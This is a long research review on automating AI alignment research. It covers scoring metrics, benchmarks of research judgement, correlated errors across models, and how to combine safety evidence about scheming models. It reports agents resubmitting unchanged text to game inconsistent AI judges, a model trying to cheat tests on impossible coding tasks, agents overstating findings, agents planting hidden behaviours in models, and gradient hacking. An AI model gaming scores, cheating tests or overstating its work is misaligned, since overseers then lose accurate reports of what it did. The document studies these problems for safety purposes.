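Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* that a lot of alignment research already has a usable score. PGR can measure progress in helping people supervise stronger models, automated audits can measure how well a company's current models behave, and automated red teaming can test the safeguards around a model that might be misaligned. In other areas, researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and fix the loopholes until agents could score well only by producing something interesting.

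The August study supports the first part of this argument. Agents made progress against public benchmarks for ten well-known failures, and most of the improvement carried over to tests they had not seen. But people had already identified these failures, roughly agreed on what they looked like and built ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Such a failure might be harmless in today's models but could become dangerous in more capable ones.

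Leike accepts that the hard part is still unsolved. He expects that once people can no longer understand what a model is doing, alignment work will resemble improving a score on a test they can't inspect or fully trust. A reader of the essay objected that even crisp work requires a lot of judgement. An agent that writes a codebase also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and a bad decision is detectable only if it changes the score. Deciding which proposals are worth pursuing, or what many results together imply about a model's safety, is even harder to score.

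Anthropic hopes that measurable research will eventually help with work that is hard to measure. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier research questions, such as how to scope a project. This hope is reasonable, but researchers cannot use PGR to test whether the method would work on such questions. Calculating PGR requires correct labels for the ceiling and the final accuracy, so researchers can calculate it only on tasks where they already know the answers and hide them from the agents. Nobody has such labels for tasks that people cannot judge. A method that works on chat preferences, mathematics and programming might fail on those tasks, and researchers could not detect the failure from its PGR.

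Agents can game a scoring guide when the scores are inconsistent. Arcadia Impact used AI judges to score the project about Claude's influence, which was to end in a blog post. The agents found that the same text could score 3.0 or 5.75, and began resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. When the researchers asked for something new, the agents made slightly larger edits to the wording and then went back to resubmitting. The team acknowledges that the agents may have been more willing to game the task because it specified which conclusion to argue for.

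### When agents design the metrics

If a lack of good metrics is the bottleneck, an obvious next step is to have agents design them too. Carlsmith suggested in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving AI evaluation methods. Chen and colleagues want a tool that automatically builds a realistic test from a few examples of a new failure. This could greatly shorten the time between discovering a problem and working on it.

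Arcadia Impact got its best result when its original metric turned out to be too easy. The agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training would not remove it, and they reached the top score almost immediately. They then invented harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a method that worked. A second group did much the same. The team thinks the agents did better because they could no longer improve their score and could concentrate on what the researchers wanted.

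A mistake in a metric does more damage than a mistake in one experiment, because later agents will optimise for the flawed metric. Suppose an agent writes an honesty test that counts only false statements. Other agents use it to compare hundreds of training methods, and some of the best-scoring methods teach the model to mislead people by leaving things out. Scores rise with each round, and agents fill the forum with findings about which methods make models honest. The reported scores are accurate, so rerunning the experiments would reproduce them. A new metric might also miss the problem if the agent designing it only checks that it agrees with the old one. Failure-First's agents did something similar when they checked one file against another copied from it.

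Agents also seem better at exploiting metrics than at finding their flaws. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also tested whether agents could locate where someone had gamed a result, and found that current agents could not do this well enough.

People can check metrics themselves, but it takes time. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. If agents produced benchmarks as quickly as they produced training methods in that study, the same check would require reading about 80,000 items.

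## Research that only people can judge

Much of alignment research has no metric to optimise. Someone has to choose which question to study, decide what a result means and weigh arguments about systems that do not exist yet. The main check on this work is human judgement, which has a poor record when no later result shows whether it was right. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well AI models do such work, mostly by comparing them with experts.

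### Choosing between research proposals

A bad choice of project can waste months. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals. It then wrote 135 new proposals based on 45 such questions, some written by people.

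Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than expected by chance. Discussion did not increase agreement on average. Afterwards, agreement was 49% across all judgements and reached 68% only for those a researcher had made with strong confidence. These figures compare researchers from different pairs, so they do not simply reflect discussion partners persuading each other.

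For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of 166, and this left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of these, or 83% counting only the 50 pairs where the same second researcher had scored both proposals.

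The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so its true rate could be close to chance. None of the other models was clearly better than chance. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

Part of the gap arose because the models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, although the instructions told both them and the researchers not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

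Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Small differences between models mean little with only 92 pairs, but doing well on other tasks does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers discussed the proposals before giving final labels, whereas each model judged alone. The researchers spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, much less than a laboratory would spend before committing a team to a project.

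### What agreement among experts shows

The labels in TASTE record what researchers preferred, and researchers can agree and be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers then agree with probability

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

An agreement rate of 68% fits researchers who are right 80% of the time and researchers who are right 20% of the time equally well, because swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves the formula unchanged. Few people would believe that experienced researchers are usually wrong about proposals, but agreement alone cannot show whether their judgement is systematically flawed, as human judgement on a hard-to-supervise task is by definition.

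The recorded discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

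An experiment could settle some of the factual disputes, but TASTE does not track how the projects turn out. A model with a perfect score would have learned to predict the preferences of ten researchers, including their mistakes. Such a model could still help filter a long list of ideas, but it would be less useful for finding a good idea that most of the field undervalues.

### Spotting an unsound plan

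*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the narrower question of whether a planned experiment could test its hypothesis at all. It extracted 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results. It labelled each plan sound or unsound based on the soundness scores ICLR's reviewers had given the paper, and left out papers with middling scores. Twelve models, none newer than early 2026, then judged the plans under two prompts. The strict prompt told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong.

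| Model and prompt | Unsound plans approved | Sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% |

Ho and colleagues call the pattern in the first row an optimism bias. The strict prompt removed the optimism but did little to help the models tell good plans from bad ones. Guessing would score 50% on the average of the share of unsound plans rejected and the share of sound plans approved. The models scored 58.9% with the standard prompt and 58.2% with the strict one. Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 62.7% to 69.3%.

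About 42% of the plans in the benchmark are unsound. Among the plans that an average model approves under the standard prompt, about 37% are unsound. If a group of agents used such a model to review plans, an agent that read "approved" in the project notes would have only slightly more reason to trust the plan than if nobody had reviewed it.

The conference reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, so they might have marked some work down for faults that were not visible in the plan. To test for this, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers labeled unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so these labels are also somewhat noisy, but the models' optimism does not seem to come only from how the benchmark's designers made the original labels.

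### Choosing the next experiment

Models do much better when each choice produces a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did the implementation so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model cost about a thirtieth as much as the expert.

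This result seems to contradict TASTE, but the two tests differed in the feedback they gave. In Sherburn's test, a model that chose a bad experiment would see a poor score and could try something else. In TASTE, it had to pick a proposal without ever learning how the project went. The tests also used different models and subjects, so feedback may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, developers should not assume that an agent that chooses scored experiments well can also judge which questions deserve study.

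Another way to test judgement is to see whether models propose the research that people went on to do. An informal test on an online forum in July 2026 used four recent alignment papers. Seven models saw each paper's main finding, with the rest hidden, and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. Between them, the models suggested all eight of the hidden experiments or findings for one paper, but only two of seven for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers, though four papers are too few to rank models.

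*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar on a much larger scale. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people published in 2026. The models matched human researchers fairly well on broad directions but much less well on concrete approaches.

Both tests treat what human researchers did as the right answer. A model could get no credit for proposing an excellent experiment that nobody ran, and it could score well by predicting a fashionable mistake. The results are better evidence of how much models differ from human researchers than of how good the models' ideas are.

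### Drawing conclusions from open-ended work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. At least one of the original paper's authors then graded the result like a conference submission.

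The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One of the questions was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar data. The agent tried a few signals from the model's internals, found that none helped, and concluded that the internals contain no useful signal. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. The experiments may all have run correctly, but no test of the code would have caught the agent's mistake of generalizing from a few failed signals to all possible ones.

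The agent's own AI reviewer did object that a null result for six hand-designed statistics could not establish the general claim. But it raised many other objections, most of them minor, and the agent gave them all similar weight. Both agents generally responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither rethought its approach. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance.

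The internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but this does not show that AI reviewers can already judge research, or that agents only need to listen to them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. GPT-5.4 rejected everything on SoundnessBench when it had the strict prompt.

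The study is small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. However, nearly all the same failures appeared when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The reviewers also gave specific reasons that other experts can check, at least for the paper whose materials are public.

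Newer models also fall short of a professional standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### Arguments without an answer key

Conceptual questions are the hardest to build a test for, because nobody has the answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* by rating arguments rather than conclusions. For example, philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but they can more easily agree that an objection to it is relevant, or that the objection attacks a claim that isn't part of the theory.

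One example is an argument about the old problem of whether anyone can derive a moral "ought" from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like plain facts, but a critic objects that the first already contains an "ought".

That objection is wrong, though it sounds plausible. The first premise is only about what someone believes, and it could be true even if Bertie had no duty. The moral claim comes from the second premise, that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, because those include her moral beliefs. Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure on the dataset, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion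 without much thought. Prompting with examples prevented some of these failures.

The most direct recent evidence comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The index combines three benchmarks:

- An enlarged set of 1,461 rated arguments makes up 60% of the score. Models do well if their ratings match the human ones.
- Another 20% measures consistency. A model that gives a claim *A* a probability of 30%, for example, should not give "*A* and *B*" a probability of 40%.
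- The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many about how to act when others can predict your choice or when you are dealing with a copy of yourself.

As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. A model with perfect judgement would get about 91, because noise in the human ratings would limit it to about 85 on the part that uses them (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. On decision theory, Fable 5 already answers 98% of the questions correctly.

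This is real progress, but it is limited evidence about whether anyone could trust a model's conclusions. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. Other experts also rated some of the arguments, and they agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. This work was careful, but it covered a small part of the dataset and involved a small circle of researchers.

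The tests also leave out much of what a safety assessment needs. A model can be perfectly consistent and still hold false beliefs. It can recognise a bad objection to a short text but fail to notice that a long argument has left out the most important consideration. In the 2025 version of the dataset, models had written a disproportionate share of the weak arguments, so an AI judge might also have gained points by recognising the models' style. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model reaches true conclusions about, say, how a future system would behave if it had the chance to take power.

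### Why AI errors may escape reviewers

People also make mistakes on all these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers will find agents' mistakes harder to see. One reason is that agents share training and so tend to make the same mistakes. Their other reasons concern what happens when a person reviews an agent's work, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

Training for approval may mainly remove the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent would make 100 errors without such training, and a reviewer would spot half of them. If training removes 90% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, 5 visible and 50 hidden errors remain. The total falls from 100 to 55, but the hidden share rises from 50% to 91%. A reviewer who finds only 5 errors might reasonably conclude that few others remain, although there are 50.

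That calculation assumes its conclusion about which errors training removes. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a stronger effect, in which continued training makes the remaining errors increasingly hard to spot. They point to current models that write convincing false proofs and oversell unfinished work, and to Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks. These cases show that models produce work that looks better than it is. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The claim that training will hide a growing share of errors from people is still a conjecture.

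Some of the evidence points the other way. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code for signs that they had hidden or misrepresented results and found none. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. They often answered criticism with caveats, perhaps because they were trained to satisfy reviewers, but this did not fool the people who graded the papers.

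Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers would not know to look for them. There is decent evidence of odd mistakes. In TASTE, some models changed their stated preference by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' main agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection and a doctoral student in that position would probably have run another experiment.

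But those mistakes were easy to see once someone looked, and the worst flaws in the two papers were familiar ones, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. It is much harder to establish whether agents also make strange errors that reviewers usually miss. A researcher can plant errors and count how many a reviewer finds, but the worry is about errors that people would not think of and so could not plant.

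The argument that volume will strain reviewers has the best support, because they are already strained. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a proper review took an expert days. Even at one a day, one person would need more than six working years to review the 1,601 training methods that agents proposed in Anthropic's August study.

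More reviewers would help, and so would choosing better what to review. It is less certain that reviewers under pressure would miss a larger proportion of the errors in AI work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. That research makes the worry reasonable, but it did not measure how people review alignment research.

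The most speculative idea is that some correct solutions may be beyond human understanding. Bowkis and colleagues imagine arguments that depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns that a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. A proof checker can verify a proof that nobody understands, as long as people can read the statement it proves, but conceptual arguments about future systems have no such check.

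A reviewer might also be unable to tell a deep argument from a confused one. One of the two scoring methods in the 2025 dataset ignored a human rater's detailed ratings of an argument's strength and correctness if the rater found the argument very unclear, because those ratings were likely to be unreliable. This rule is sensible for short arguments about familiar topics. For now, agents' papers seem hard to read mainly because they are badly written. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were still dense and full of hedges after someone asked the agents to make them more accessible.

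### From an honesty test to an honest model

A competent reviewer can miss a wrong inference, as in this invented example. A research agent asks a model 500 factual questions, then asks them again in situations where a false answer would help the model finish a task, such as closing a sale. The agent counts a lie whenever the second answer contradicts the first. It counts 60 lies (12%) for the previous model and 5 (1%) for the new one. The agent writes that the new model is honest, and a safety assessment cites this as evidence that the model is not scheming.

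The code is correct, and anyone who reruns the test will get about the same numbers. A reviewer with an hour might check both and approve the report. The weak step is calling the model "honest", which turns a result about 500 questions into a claim about what the model is like.

How much the test should change anyone's mind depends on what the agent compares the honest model with. Suppose there is an 80% chance, before the test, that the model is honest in general. An honest model would score 1% or less with probability 0.95. If the only alternative is a model that lies freely and has a 0.02 chance of such a score, then

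P(honest | score) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02) ≈ 99%.

But a model might instead have learned to recognise tests of this kind and to tell the truth in them. It might score 1% or less with probability 0.90. With that as the alternative,

P(honest | score) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 81%.

The same result raises the estimate from 80% to either 99% or 81%, depending on which alternative the agent uses. The agent never had to state its choice, so the reviewer could not dispute it.

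The reviewer could stop the error by asking what else would produce a score of 1% and requesting an experiment in which the explanations predict different results. For example, the agent could put similar temptations into long tasks that closely resemble the model's ordinary work. The original claim is wrong if the model lies in 9% of those tasks and better supported if it still lies in only 1%, although a sufficiently capable model might recognise that test too.

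Until someone has run the follow-up, the reviewer can insist on a narrower sentence: "On these 500 questions, the new model contradicted itself under pressure less often than the old one." The reviewer has to do this before the finding enters the shared record, because an agent that later reads "the new model is honest" will not see that the evidence was narrower than the claim. The reviewer should also say that this objection alone is enough to block the conclusion. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer made a very similar objection, and the agent treated it as one more item on the list.

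## Correlated errors and the adding up of evidence

A safety assessment combines many findings, and the strength of the combined evidence depends partly on whether their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together. Ten favourable results are much stronger evidence than one if each could be wrong only for its own reasons, but they may be little better than one if all ten would be wrong for the same reason.

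An assessment can therefore fail even if every finding in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation failure. The uncertainty stated in each paper may be correct, but the overall estimate will be overconfident if whoever combines the papers treats those uncertainties as independent.

### Sharing an error without communicating

Agents can pass errors to each other through a shared record, but they can also make the same error without any contact. Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If one copy tends to misread a certain kind of result, they all do. This probably explains why separate groups of Claude agents made the same mistakes in Arcadia Impact's projects.

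Different models can share errors because they learned from much of the same text. Developers may also train several agents with the same reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of an output. If the reward model scores firm conclusions more highly, the agents may all learn to overstate their findings.

Other shared errors come from outside the agents. Human reviewers with the same bias may approve the same kind of mistake in unrelated projects. Two papers may also use the same interpretability technique or assume the same theory, so a human researcher and an AI agent could make the same error without having read each other's work.

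### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Questions that either model got right are excluded because accurate models often agree just by being correct. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

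Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure:

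similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar to others at their level, even when compared only with models from other developers. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

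Similar errors make models worse at checking each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key, and each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The effect remained after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. An agent's mistake is most likely to get past a reviewer that would have made it too, because that reviewer will mark the wrong answer as right.

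These models are old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often didn't pick it.

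Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the test rather than in the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a popular benchmark that all 37 models missed, and in some cases the models gave the same answer because the question was flawed. Such questions could make the models' mistakes look more alike than they are, but they are unlikely to explain gaps as large as 60% against 33%.

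Models also fail together on tasks that are easy to check. Chen (2026) reports in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that every model failed on the same 7.9% of a set of programming problems. Chen graded the answers by running the code. But all these studies used tasks that researchers could grade, so they do not show how often models would misread the same red-teaming transcript.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

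Suppose *n* models each estimate something, their errors have variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is *r*. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/*n*. The panel is therefore worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent opinions. With *r* = 0.3, ten models count as 2.7 opinions, a hundred as about 3.3, and a thousand also as about 3.3. The number can never exceed 1/*r*. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the formula to AI auditors and points out that at *r* = 0.5, no number of them is worth more than two.

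In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

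Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

A panel can still be useful when its judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

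Averaging removes random noise, which can make a biased panel look reliable. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 but whose random errors are independent. Averaging their judgments cuts the noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but it removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

Using models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. If two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, they both accept it with probability

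*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 20% and *r* = 0.36, the probability that both models are wrong is 9.8%. Reducing *r* to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, while reducing *p* to 15% and leaving *r* at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used 15 open-weight models to test whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation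 also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Ten papers that call a model safe

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour, and that theory might be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but invented ones show how much this could matter.

Suppose a paper calls the model "safe" with these probabilities:

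| The truth | Chance that a paper says "safe" |
|---|---|
| The model is safe | 0.9 |
| The model is scheming and the paper's key assumption holds | 0.3 |
| The model is scheming and the assumption fails | 0.9 |

The assumption fails with probability 0.1. If the model is scheming, one paper therefore says "safe" with probability

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The paper favours safety by 0.9/0.36, or 2.5 to 1. If ten such papers each rely on a different assumption, and the assumptions fail independently, together the papers favour safety by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500 to 1.

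If all ten share one assumption, it either holds for all of them or fails for all of them. The chance that a scheming model gets ten favourable papers is then

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035.

A safe model gets ten favourable papers with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The evidence now favours safety by only about 10 to 1.

| Papers that say "safe" | Odds for safety, independent assumptions | Odds for safety, one shared assumption |
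|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 6.3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 98 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 9,500 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Someone who started from even odds would put the chance of scheming at about 0.01% in the first case and 9% in the second. A developer might reasonably deploy a model at 0.01% and hold it back at 9%, although the contents of the papers are the same in both cases.

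More papers of the same kind cannot raise the odds above 10 to 1, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the assumption fails, in which case none of them can detect scheming. If testing the assumption reduced its chance of failure to 1%, the same ten papers would favour safety by about 100 to 1. Without that test, splitting the papers into two groups of five that rely on different assumptions, which fail independently, would give about 93 to 1.

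### Why unknown dependencies are the hard part

This calculation is easy once someone knows that the papers share an assumption. Some shared assumptions are easy to find, for example when two papers use the same technique. But researchers may not write down an assumption that their whole field takes for granted, and agents trained on that field's papers might not either.

An error that all judges share may be impossible to detect from their scores. If five judges each give a report 8 out of 10, the report may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may have scored it three points too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, in general, nobody can identify such an error from the judges' scores or disagreements without further assumptions. Identifying it requires outside evidence of the report's quality that does not contain the same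 error.

Logic can provide a little of this evidence. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, we can tell without an answer key that they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, so the method misses the error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their answers. It would not help with a consistent but mistaken theory of how models behave.

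Someone who had measured the correlation between every pair of papers could still badly misjudge the evidence. In the ten-paper example, if the model is scheming, the correlation between any two papers' errors is only about 0.14. By the formula, the ten papers then count as 4.4 independent ones, which would favour safety by about 57 to 1 (2.5⁴·⁴), but the correct figure is 10 to 1. The formula describes how much an average varies, which may not reflect a rare event that makes all the papers fail at once.

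Chen found such a gap in real models. All 67 models missed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Errors can also be related as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose two fair coin tosses determine whether three papers are wrong. The first paper is wrong if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin lands heads, and the third if the coins match. Learning that one paper is wrong doesn't change the probability that either of the others is wrong. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if their errors were independent.

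Dependencies between papers can also appear suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model cannot deliberately influence how training changes it (gradient hacking). If Agent N+1 learns to do this, all of those papers become unreliable at once. Their errors might have looked independent for every earlier agent, so the dependency would not have shown up in past data.

Some methods try to find dependent agents and give them less weight. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes one that aims to count a group of similar agents as roughly one vote. It works on a set of questions, each with a known list of possible answers. A safety assessment, however, has one main question, and the dependencies may be among the arguments rather than the agents.

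### What safety-case methods offer

Engineers who must show that aircraft or nuclear plants are safe have worked on this problem for decades. A safety case breaks a claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Some methods then calculate how confident people should be in the original claim.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied one such method to part of an argument, with only seven components, that a model could not help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), which they thought would be very hard. The calculation assumes that the seven components are independent and that all must hold. They suggest that an argument with several different lines of support for the same claim might do better.

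How much better depends on how those lines of support are related. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with three supporting claims, in which people have 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the supporting claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each supports the conclusion, with independent doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |
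| Each supports the conclusion, but they overlap completely | The highest of the three | 90% |
| All three must hold, and their relation is unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 55% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, even though confidence in the three claims is the same in every case. Under this method, assessors must state which case applies, and they can try several to see how much the choice changes the result.

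For more complicated relations, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of uncertain facts with arrows showing which facts affect the probabilities of others. Assessors give each fact a probability table, and software calculates how learning one fact should change their confidence in the rest. In the ten-paper example, the network would have an arrow from the shared assumption to each paper. Assessors could set the assumption to "false" and see how little the papers would then show.

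Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar problem in software testing. Engineers use one specification to derive both the program and the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. If the specification is wrong, the program and the oracle are both more likely to be wrong. With the probabilities in their example, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time. If the engineers first make sure the specification is easy to test, the figure falls to 13%.

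A favourable result from a second line of evidence does not always increase confidence. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) used a belief network to combine testing with a formal check that a program meets its specification. In one plausible case, adding the formal check reduced the remaining doubt to a third. In others, a successful check lowered overall confidence.

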